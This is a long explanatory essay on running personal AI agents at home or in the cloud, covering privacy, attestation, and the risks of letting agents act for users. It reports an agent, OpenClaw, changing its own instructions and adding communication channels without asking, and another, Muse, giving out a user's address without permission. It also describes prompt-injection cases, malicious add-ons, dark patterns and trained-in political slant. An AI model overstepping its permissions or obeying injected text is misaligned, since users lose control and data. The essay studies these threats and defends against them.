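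The paper's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it applies only if the right model is always picked for each question from more than 20. The test of chat answers was also fairly easy, since an answer counted as a success if it was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, itself an open-weight model.

Other tests suggest that home models do well at reading supplied text. *As We May Search* (2026) gave five retrieved passages to a 7-billion-parameter model on an old laptop. The model's responses contained the correct answer to 56% of the questions, compared with 60% for GPT-4o-mini, an old, small cloud model. In *OpenJarvis*, the 122-billion-parameter model that Buterin tried averaged 80.3% across eight benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

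The results are worse for long tasks, in which an early mistake can ruin later steps. *AgBench* (Han and Saikumar, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks, such as analysing files, finding information online and editing spreadsheets. A 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 completed 35 of them when it worked on one at a time but only 12 when it worked on eight at once, while the success rate of agents using a cloud model stayed fairly stable. A home machine may therefore perform badly if it has to filter a feed, check a podcast and compare vacuum cleaners at the same time.

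### What if the other side has a better model?

Advertisers and political campaigns can pay for the strongest models available and use far more computation on each item than a user's device can. An advertiser that expects a million people to see one post can afford to have the best model rewrite it for an hour, while a user's phone may have a tenth of a second to judge it.

But a filter can work even if it is less capable than the model that wrote the advert. ModernBERT, the small detector described earlier, found nearly all the covert adverts that much larger language models wrote. A sales message has to mention what it is selling, and recognising that is easier than writing a persuasive advert. Fact-checking has a similar advantage, because official crime figures stay the same however cleverly the host talks about them.

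In other cases, such as the fitness coach's well-hidden payment, a better model would not help much either. If a campaign spreads one misleading story across fifty accounts, a filter that checks each post in isolation will miss the pattern, however large its model is.

The gap matters most when detecting manipulation takes careful reasoning. A strong model could write an argument in which every sentence is true but something is left out so subtly that only a similarly strong model would notice. Home models would be able to detect that technique in perhaps a year, but by then the other side would have a newer model. Nobody seems to have measured how much persuasion works this way. A small model could probably detect cruder steering, such as the flat descriptions of rival books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, if it could compare them with the descriptions of the promoted books.

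The gap is more worrying when the opponent wants to take control of the agent, because open models are especially far behind in security. Such an attacker would gain little from a filter that can only hide posts, but a lot from an agent with access to e-mail and payments.

### Why not rent a server?

If the best models do not fit on home hardware, the agent can run in a data centre instead. This is usually more efficient, because a data-centre chip can read a model's parameters once and use them for many people's requests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 requests together gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as handling them one by one.

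Buterin wants local models to be the default for privacy reasons, and fears that people are about to make it normal to feed their entire lives to cloud-based AI. This concern is especially serious for filtering agents, because the server's operator could see the user's instructions and nearly everything the user reads, including posts from family. A person who tells an agent to hide diet adverts, gambling offers and appeals to guilt reveals their own weaknesses, and advertisers would pay for that information.

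In *Guardian Angels*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) agrees that ordinary cloud services are not private enough. Under the third-party doctrine in American law, information that people hand to a company largely loses its constitutional protection against searches. Gwern accepts that running models at home preserves at least some of that protection but still considers home models a dangerous temptation.

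One reason is that most people do not want to run the software themselves. Gwern quotes Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal: "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will." Very few people run their own e-mail servers, although they could, and the software for running models on graphics cards is harder to manage. Gwern thinks that enthusiasts overlook this because they don't count the time they spend on it.

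Gwern also argues that homes are bad places to keep a valuable computer. Relatives and thieves can get at it, internet connections fail, household wiring limits how much power it can draw, and fires can destroy it. Attackers also have AI models that are getting better at finding weaknesses in amateur setups. Gwern therefore expects personal agents to run on tamper-proof cloud servers, with encrypted connections and a way for users to check what each server is doing.

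### How a server can prove what it is running

That check is called attestation. It relies on a protected area inside a processor, known as a trusted execution environment, which is designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. A typical check has five steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify its signatures.
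2. When the server loads a program into the protected area, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The user's device sends a random number. The chip signs a statement containing that number, the fingerprint and a fresh encryption key. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old statement.
4. The device verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
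5. If both are correct, the device encrypts the user's request so that only the program in the protected area can read it.

Language models complicate this because they run on two chips. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that uses one protected environment on the main processor and another on the graphics processor, and encrypts the data passing between them. The researchers wrote their own protocol because no ready-made code protected the whole route from the user's device to the model.

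Without this kind of protection, renting a machine gives the user much less assurance of privacy. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) describes dedicated cloud graphics processors as more private than a company's ordinary AI service, but "with limited guarantees".

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses similar ideas in a consumer product. When a request is too hard for the model on an iPhone, the phone can encrypt it and send it to servers built with Apple's chips. Apple designed these servers to delete each request after answering it and to prevent its own staff from reading it. The company publishes a log of the servers' software so that outside researchers can inspect that software, and the phone will not send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. The user has nothing to maintain, but still has to trust Apple a great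 deal, because Apple makes the phone, the chips and the server software, and decides which models run on the servers.

Attestation also has limits that good engineering cannot remove. It shows which program is running but not whether the program is any good, so someone independent has to read the code. It also does not stop the operator from raising the price or closing the service. It is only as reliable as the hardware, whose protections researchers have broken repeatedly.

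In some attacks, the attacker runs a hostile program on the same machine and works out secrets from timing or from shared parts of the processor. In others, an attacker with physical access places a device between the processor and its memory to record or replay the encrypted data. Attackers who extract a chip's signing key can make a compromised machine pass attestation. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with updates, but they commonly exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. This is a serious gap, because the people with the easiest physical access work for the data centre, and attestation was meant to remove the need to trust them.

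### Who is right about home?

Buterin's own account supports some of Gwern's case. He uses an unusual version of Linux, isolates programs from one another and wrote some of the software himself. He warns readers not to copy his tools and assume they are secure. ThatPrivacyGuy also concedes that home hosting takes a lot of time and technical skill. Buterin suggests that people who cannot afford a powerful laptop share a machine with friends. This solves the cost problem, but one friend then has to maintain the machine and may be able to see what the others read.

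However, Gwern's argument applies mainly to home servers. A phone app that downloads and runs a small model needs no more maintenance than any other app, and Bouncer already has such a mode. Theft and malicious software are still risks, but anyone who reads their feed on a phone already faces them.

The two writers also have different products in mind. Gwern wants a model trained to emulate its user, which would work around the clock, cost more than $1,000 a month, and be too demanding for any phone to run. A filter that needs a few minutes of computation a day would be much easier to run on local hardware.

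Buterin and Gwern disagree less about attested servers than they seem to. Buterin says that trusted execution environments "get broken all the time", but he still recommends them for requests that have to leave the house, provided that the user's own device verifies the attestation. A server with imperfect protection leaks much less than one with none. Gwern could fairly reply that homes are often broken into as well, but a burglar gets one household's data, while a flaw in a widely used chip could expose the users of every server that contains it.

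The case for running the model locally is strong for filtering, because the filter handles the most private information and needs the least computation. It is weaker for difficult fact-checking, because the material being checked, such as a podcast, is usually public, the checking takes a lot of computation, and the agent has to send its searches to somebody else's computer anyway.

### Splitting the work

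Because some jobs suit a local model and others suit a cloud model, many designs use both. Han and Saikumar tested one arrangement in which a cloud model leads and hands some actions to a local model, and another in which a local model leads and consults a cloud model when it needs help. They found that mixed designs can complete more tasks, but do not necessarily cost less than using the cloud for everything. How much private information leaves the device depends on when the cloud model gets involved and what it receives. Han and Saikumar suggest further work on designs in which the local model leads.

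Buterin also wants the local model to remove private details before it queries a stronger model. When the podcast host mentions a man's release on bail next to a stabbing, the local agent could send those two sentences to the stronger model to check whether they imply a connection that they do not state. The query does not need to include who the user is, which podcast they listen to or what else they have heard that day.

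Removing names is often not enough, because a series of harmless questions can identify the person who asked them. Buterin therefore adds a payment system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let users prove they have paid without revealing who they are or which earlier requests were theirs. He also adds a mixnet, a chain of relays that shuffles many people's messages together so that the server can't link requests by their internet address. The model would run in an attested environment. An attacker would then have to break several protections to connect a question with a person.

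These layers are still mostly a plan. Buterin had not yet set up anonymous web searches, although he keeps a local copy of Wikipedia so he needs fewer. In principle, fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the hardware. But it is so slow that, by his estimate, anyone who can afford to run a model that way could afford to run the same model at home.

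Some questions also lose their meaning when the agent removes the private details. The agent has to name the city to check whether crime has doubled under a particular mayor. It has to send most of the sister's post about the hospital closure to ask whether the post is manipulative, and she never agreed to that.

A split design also relies on the smaller model to detect when a task needs the larger one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sends easy questions to small local models and hard ones to a large cloud model. Even when it routed only 80% of questions correctly, it used 64% less energy than sending everything to the cloud. In that simulation, a routing mistake only meant that the large model answered the question. Privacy mistakes are harder to repair, because the agent cannot take back a private message it has already sent to a server.

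## Is it safe to let it act for its user?

If a filter hides the wrong post, its user can get it back as long as the filter keeps a list of what it removed. An agent that buys, replies, cancels or negotiates can lose its user's money or give away private data, and often nobody can undo the damage.

### What people delegate in late 2026

Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had created one, according to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). Meta says people use it mostly for shopping.

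Bob Lindsey, a retiree in Houston, asked Muse to clear out his old e-mails. Muse found that a shop had cut the price of some shirts he had just bought, and suggested asking for the difference. The shop refused, so Muse suggested how to word a request for a one-time exception, and Lindsey got $54.11 back. Muse can also make phone calls. It cancelled one of his subscriptions and negotiated another down, which saves him about $500 a year.

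These benefits are real, but Muse runs on Meta's computers, so it is what Kapoor and colleagues call a platform agent. Its popularity shows that people want to delegate these chores, but not that they would run the software themselves.

People are warier about payment. Surveys cited by NPR found that shoppers are getting more comfortable with agents but would still rather make the final purchase themselves. Lindsey connected a credit card but not a bank account. Meta says Muse checks with its user before taking sensitive actions, yet one man told NPR that his agent gave his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. The bank Wells Fargo now says customers who hand their login to an agent are solely responsible for anything it does.

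### How a post can give orders

The man's address may have got out through an ordinary mistake. With prompt injection, a stranger can cause such a leak deliberately by writing text that the agent obeys. Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over anything in a post or page, but this is only a learned tendency. Nothing enforces it the way an operating system stops one program from reading another's memory.

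A filtering agent is especially exposed to hijacking because its job is to read material from people who want to influence its user. At 500 posts a day, it reads 182,500 a year. If one post in 10,000 contained an attempt to hijack it and one attempt in ten worked (both rates are invented), the agent would face about 18 attempts a year, and about two would succeed.

The harm an attacker could do by manipulating an agent depends on what the agent is able to do. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in 2025 about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick such an agent into sending them private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, although an agent that can pay for things could still waste its user's money.

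Running the model at home protects the user from the company that would otherwise host it, but not from the people whose posts it reads. The feed contains the same posts wherever the model runs, and a home computer probably holds more private data than a cloud account does. The agent also still needs an internet connection to shop, answer messages or look things up, and even a search query can carry private text to an outsider. NVIDIA promises in its guide to running an agent with a local model that no data leaves the machine "unless you add cloud or external integrations", but an agent that shops or answers e-mail needs those integrations.

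### What happened with OpenClaw

OpenClaw shows what can go wrong with an agent on the user's own machine. This open-source program runs continuously, remembers conversations, works with the user's files and apps, and can use a cloud or local model. Its developers first called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It spread very fast in early 2026. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 March, users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred, or bookmarked, its code 337,000 times, and more than 37,200 published add-ons were available.

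Security researchers soon found serious problems, some of them ordinary software flaws that the developers patched on 30 January. Securonix explains that one of these flaws affected even copies that accepted connections only from the user's own computer, because an attacker could get in through the user's browser. When another security company checked, 78% of the copies that outsiders could reach over the internet were still running versions from before the patch.

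Other problems came from OpenClaw's design. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin quotes researchers who found that it could change its own basic instructions and add new communication channels without asking a person. In one demonstration, researchers asked it to summarise some web pages, one of which contained instructions to download and run a program.

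The add-ons caused the most trouble. An OpenClaw add-on, or "skill", is a text file that teaches the agent how to do a task, often with programs attached. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish one on ClawHub, the main marketplace. On 1 February, the company Koi Security revealed a campaign of malicious add-ons, later called ClawHavoc. By 5 February, analysts had traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers used names similar to those of popular add-ons and inflated their download counts and ratings. The add-ons stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and the keys used to pay for AI services. This was easy because, as Lakera points out, add-ons ran with the user's full privileges, without a sandbox to restrict what they could reach.

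OpenClaw then began scanning add-ons with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, argues that code scanners cannot solve the problem, because an add-on can do harm through plain-language instructions that the model follows. VirusTotal (2026) partly addresses this by using a language model to read the whole add-on and summarise what it does. But hostile text can mislead that model too, and scanning add-ons does not protect against hostile web pages.

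### Where the 15% figure comes from

Buterin also quotes the claim that "roughly 15%" of OpenClaw add-ons contained malicious instructions. The figure appears to come from Gen Digital (2026), which sells security software. The company said in a 4 February press release promoting a service that checks agents that its researchers had found such instructions in nearly 15% "of the skills seen". That wording doesn't make clear which add-ons they had seen or what they counted as malicious.

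Other companies got lower figures. Koi Security's first audit found 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857, or 12%, and Bitdefender later found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. Snyk scanned 3,984, and human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9%. Snyk also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the add-ons it scanned, a broader measure that gives a figure close to Gen's.

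Automatic scanners also disagree with one another. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis in which three scanners checked 67,453 add-on submissions. Of the add-ons that at least one scanner flagged, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% by all three. The 15% figure is therefore best treated as one company's early estimate, at the high end of the range.

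Even the lowest of these rates is bad for software with access to everything on a computer. Someone who installs ten add-ons at random has a 17% chance of getting at least one that is malicious if the rate is 1.9%, and an 80% chance if it is 15%. People don't choose at random, but the attackers had manipulated the ratings that people would use to choose.

### Do adverts work on agents?

A seller or platform may influence an agent to buy the wrong thing even without hijacking it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested this with a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. They asked three models to pick something a typical person would like.

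They then estimated how much each feature changed the odds of a purchase. A feature with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, so a product's chance of being chosen goes from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}$$

For example, an "Overall Pick" tag had a coefficient of 1.897 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which multiplies the odds that the model chooses the product by about 6.7 and raises a 10% chance to 42.6%. The table gives the new chance for a product that each model would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last two rows are calculated from the published coefficients.

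| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Move to top row with "Sponsored" tag | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

The models were slightly less likely to choose products labelled as adverts, whereas labels made no significant difference to people in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. But paid adverts usually get a better position as well as a label, and for two of the three models the position raised a product's chances far more than the label lowered them. The models also strongly favoured products tagged "Overall Pick", a tag the platform awards. An agent like this would resist a labelled advert while following the platform's own recommendations,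 which is a poor result for software meant to make its user less dependent on platforms.

Sellers can also influence agents directly. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent's model. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but the most successful one added 23.6 points.

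Telling the models to ignore position barely helped, but telling them to put price first weakened the effect of "Overall Pick". The newest models made almost no mistakes when asked for a particular brand, colour or budget. This is encouraging for user-configured agents, because a request for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a two-year guarantee leaves less room for influence than a request for a good vacuum cleaner.

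Agents may also have to deal with other agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), customers' agents found and paid restaurants and building contractors that had their own agents. Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 did almost as well. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models. These two would fit on a home computer, so a user who chooses one for privacy may get an agent that is easier to cheat.

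All the models were also biased toward the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a slow one. Even Sonnet 4.5, which resisted fake awards well, took the first offer every time in some tests. A simple program could probably prevent this by collecting all the offers and showing them to the model together. In the study by Maier and colleagues, asking for a comparison table made travel assistants less biased in a similar way.

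### Pages designed to deceive

Online shops often use dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they did not mean to make. Examples include a pre-ticked box for insurance and a subscription that is much harder to cancel than to start. Tests on 2025 models don't yet support Buterin's hope that software on the user's side could tip the fight against such tricks "radically in favor of the defender".

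*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 700 tasks that each contained a dark pattern, 600 on artificial sites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. An agent could always avoid the dark pattern and still finish the task. The table shows how often the dark patterns worked.

| Who did the tasks | Artificial sites | Real sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% |
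| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Magnitude software | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| OpenAI o3, with Browser Use software | 59.6% | 55.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% |

When the researchers removed the tricks from the artificial sites, the agents completed nearly every task, so the tricks caused the failures. More capable models were often easier to trick. In one family of Qwen models, the tricks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model with 3 billion parameters and 73.7% of the time against the one with 72 billion. This may be partly because the smallest model, which completed only 11.7% of its tasks, did not get far enough to fall for some of the tricks.

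This can't be the whole explanation, because letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer had a similar effect. In one task, a pop-up urged shoppers to buy a particular air fryer before it was gone. With a short limit on its reasoning, the model dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. With a long limit, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a clue that the advertised air fryer might be worthwhile, and bought that one.

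Other tests found lower rates or a different pattern. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on four specially built sites, where a single dark pattern worked 41% of the time on average. The agents best at completing tasks were also the most vulnerable. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), all six agents avoided fake popularity claims, which had been among the most effective tricks in *DECEPTICON*. But the agents rarely identified these claims as manipulative and often avoided them by luck, for example by picking the first reasonably priced item.

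The design of each trick matters a great deal, and none of these studies measures how often an ordinary shopping trip goes wrong. Newer work tests subtler influences. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) pairs tasks that are identical except for one misleading chart, to measure whether the chart changes what an agent does.

The best current models are much more capable than those of 2025, and their makers have had time to train them against these tricks. The older results are still relevant to home users because their models are probably a year or more behind the best.

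Warning the agent helps only a little. Cuvin and colleagues gave their agents definitions and examples of dark patterns, which reduced the tricks' success by an average of 12%. Having a second model point out the suspicious parts of each page reduced it by 28.6%. Even then, some agents noticed a trick and fell for it anyway, or misunderstood a double negative and agreed to share data. Restricting what an agent can do therefore seems safer than relying on its judgement.

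### What protection costs

A sandbox limits an agent to certain files and connections. Buterin runs most of his models in one that gives them access to a single folder and whatever else he adds. A small separate program lets the agent read his messages and write to him, but holds any message to somebody else until he approves it. He also suggests allowing only models without internet access to read private messages, which would prevent Willison's combination. However, such a model could not look up a restaurant that a friend mentioned.

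Spending limits are even simpler. Buterin considers it reasonable to let an agent spend up to $100 a day without asking. This caps the daily loss however badly the model is fooled, but an attacker could still take $3,000 in a month if the user never checked the account. The cap also doesn't protect privacy. Buterin warns that payments can themselves leak private data, so he would limit their number and what they contain.

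A more thorough defence separates the part of the agent that reads from the part that acts. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL in 2025 that does this. In the vacuum cleaner example, it would work roughly as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: get the price from each of four shops, choose the lowest, and ask the user to approve the purchase.
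2. A second model reads the shops' pages. It has no tools, so it can only fill in the blanks in the program, such as the price.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before any action, it checks the user's rules, such as never sending an address to anyone but the chosen shop.

A hostile page can still show a false price, but it cannot add a step that forwards the user's e-mail, because the model that reads the page does not write the program. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

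That loss is small, but some useful requests don't fit the design. "Do whatever my landlord's e-mail asks" requires the agent to take instructions from something it reads. Muse found Lindsey's refund by connecting a receipt with an advert in his inbox, and an advert is untrusted content. A separated agent could still report the lower price and let the user decide what to do, as Lindsey did when he wrote to the shop himself.

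The same idea makes filtering much safer. The model that reads a feed needs no passwords, no payment card and no way to send messages. It only has to return "show" or "hide" and a reason. If it judges each post separately, a hostile post can change only its own verdict. The danger comes from giving one agent, with one memory, access to both the feed and the credit card. A user who wants both filtering and buying should run them as two agents and pass as little text as possible from the filtering agent to the buying agent.

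### How much does a second approval help?

Buterin proposes that risky actions should require both the human and the model to agree, and that the human should be able to overrule the model only after a delay or some extra effort. He hopes the two fail in different ways. People get distracted and don't study the latest scams, while attackers can design text to fool a model.

Suppose that each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the same tricks fool both, they miss 10%, and the second approval adds nothing. In between, when each misses a share $p$ and their mistakes have correlation $\rho$,

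$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

An attack succeeds when both miss it. With $p$ = 0.1, that would happen in 10 out of 1,000 attacks if the mistakes were independent, 55 if they had a correlation of 0.5, and 100 if they overlapped completely.

With prompt injection, the model's mistakes could be close to independent of the user's. Text that hijacks a model usually does not fool a person who then sees a request to send their tax return to a stranger. The model may also catch scams that the user misses. When Buterin tested his model, it refused to send a scam e-mail, and on a second attempt it warned him to reconsider.

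Using a model to approve the agent's actions works only if that model has not read the hostile text. If the same hijacked model both proposes and approves an action, the user is the only effective check. A separate model should review the action, and it should see only the user's original request and the proposed action.

Dark patterns are more likely to fool both the user and the agent. Tang and colleagues had 22 people do some tasks alone and watch recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing others, with the option to stop it. People and agents tended to fail on the same tricks. The researchers stress that the reasons differed, since people followed habit while agents concentrated on finishing the task. But the two-approver calculation depends only on whether both miss the same attack. The table shows how often people avoided five of the harder tricks.

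| Trick | Alone | Watching the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to share personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |

Only about a dozen people contributed to each figure, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Watching the agent helped against most of the tricks, but largely because people stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

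A person who trusts the model will also check its proposals less carefully. If that person misses half of the attacks that the model has approved, instead of a tenth, then 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of all attacks get through. An approval window can reduce this problem by showing facts that ordinary software has collected, such as the total price, the recipient and any recurring charge, instead of the model's explanation.

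Requiring two approvals also blocks more legitimate actions. If the human and the model each wrongly refuse 5% of them independently, together they block nearly 10%. A person who has to approve forty actions a day will soon stop reading the requests. It makes sense to require both approvals only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as a large payment, a message to a new recipient or a change to the agent's own settings. The agent can compare prices without asking.

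## Why trust a model its user did not train?

Approvals and spending caps limit what a hijacked agent can do. They do little about a model whose training biased it towards someone other than the user, because it can harm the user through ordinary decisions, such as which posts to hide or which vacuum cleaner to list first.

A user who has a copy of the model decides where it runs, who sees its inputs and when it changes. Even two committees of the US House of Representatives that harshly criticise Chinese models said in November 2026 that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when companies run the models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But having a copy does not reveal what training made the model favour, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers and nobody can reliably read a preference for a brand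 or a party out of them.

Suppose the woman in the opening example has a filter that hides 5% of the posts criticising one political party and 10% of those criticising its rival. Each decision to hide a post could look reasonable by itself. The filter would bias what she reads even though it runs on her own machine and sends nothing to anybody.

### What the user still trusts

A local agent has several parts, and different people control each of them.

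| Part | Who controls it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, and anyone who compressed or edited the copy | The model favours somebody else, always or only on a hidden trigger |
| Runtime, the program that loads and runs the model | Its maintainers, and the authors of the code it includes | It copies the user's reading to an outsider or changes the model's answers |
| Browser extension or app | Its publisher, who can usually send automatic updates | It reads every page or changes the default rules |
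| Add-ons | Often strangers | They steal files and passwords |
| Search engine and the pages it returns | The search company and the publishers | The fact-checker sees only some of the evidence |

The weights alone can be the work of more people than the user realises. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen that fits on a gaming graphics card. A research group had compressed Alibaba's model to about 2 bits per parameter. Someone else had then replaced 144 blocks of parameters with altered ones from a third party's release. Ko could verify which blocks had changed but not how the new values had been computed.

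People who install a finished app may not know whose model it contains. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, notes that the loose licences of Chinese open models let companies build products on them without disclosing it.

A user who checks the software once also has to trust every later update. Gwern cites the case of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. A contributor calling themselves Jia Tan did about two years of useful work on it, became a maintainer, and added a backdoor that a programmer discovered in 2024. Volunteers who build a free filtering agent would have few defences against such a patient attacker.

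### Why inspection never finishes

Open code reduces the need for trust but cannot remove it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described altering a compiler, the program that turns code people can read into instructions a computer can run. Whenever the altered compiler processed Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account.

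Anyone who read the compiler's code would have noticed the alteration, so Thompson added a second one. It made the compiler recognise its own code and insert both alterations whenever someone used it to build a new compiler. He could then delete both from the readable code, and every compiler built from that code with the altered compiler would still contain the secret password.

Ken Thompson concluded in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A suspicious user could examine a compiler with another tool, but somebody compiled that tool too, and the same problem continues down to the chip.

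David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, later showed that people can expose Thompson's trick by building the same code with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results, since an attacker would have to corrupt both. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, concludes instead that important systems need independent limits on what they can do, whoever wrote them. Separating the agent that reads from the agent that pays is one such limit.

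Language models are harder to inspect than Thompson's compiler, because most come without anything comparable to readable code. Buterin notes in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* that nearly all "open" models are only open-weight.

### Political slant in Chinese models

Several of the local systems described earlier, including ClaimCheck and Buterin's assistant, use Qwen models. What Chinese developers train into their models therefore matters in practice to anyone who wants to run an agent at home.

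The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested some of these models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English.

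CAISI is not a neutral examiner, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to announce that "American AI dominates". But academic researchers have found similar patterns with better-controlled tests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same political requests and changed only the country. Chinese models refused requests about China much more often than requests about a foreign or fictional place. They also refused to help organise gatherings, even peaceful ones that supported the government, more often than they refused to help express opinions.

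That pattern resembles the way Chinese censors treat social media, and general caution would not produce it. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction on a company's servers affects only that company's service, while one in the model's weights is present in every copy. Their experiments could not distinguish between the two kinds of restriction, but the difference between China and other countries also appeared in open-weight models.

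A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that can describe pictures, all small enough to run on a good home computer. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals became rarer and answers that promoted the Chinese government's account became more common. For instance, a model might describe detention facilities in Xinjiang as "vocational training centers". This trend makes the slant harder for users to notice, though it may not reflect a deliberate change of policy, because the four Qwen models also differed in size and design.

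The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, both chaired by Republicans, published their report on 20 November 2026. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American networks adopted because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense.

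Much of the report is about economic dependence, which matters less to someone who already has a working copy of the model on their own disk. Of the recommendations Smalley (2026) lists in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an "AI bill of materials" would probably help home users most, if it listed the models in a product.

Few posts in most American or European feeds are about Taiwan or Xinjiang, so this slant would rarely change what a filter hides. It matters more for fact-checking. Colville and colleagues found that it extends to less obvious subjects, such as religion and culture. The slant also shows that a preference trained into a model can survive in the copies people run at home.

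Another CAISI result is more worrying for an agent that takes actions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Any attacker could exploit this weakness, even if the developer were loyal to the user.

### How much can retraining remove?

Many people download "abliterated" models, which someone has edited to stop them refusing requests. Ko tested whether this editing also removes political slant. The models judged pairs of statements, one matching the Taiwanese government's position and the other Beijing's. A score of +1 meant that a model consistently agreed with Taiwan's side, and −1 with Beijing's.

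The edit stopped Qwen from refusing questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and raised its scores by 0.21 to 0.34. But the edited model still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether Ko asked in English or in either Chinese script. Four sentences of instructions raised its scores much more, to between +0.93 and +0.97.

Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so a party to the dispute, but the comparison between the edited and unedited models does not depend on who is right about Taiwan. The result is encouraging for agents that follow written instructions, because a user who knows about a slant can correct it in a minute, but the user has to know about it first.

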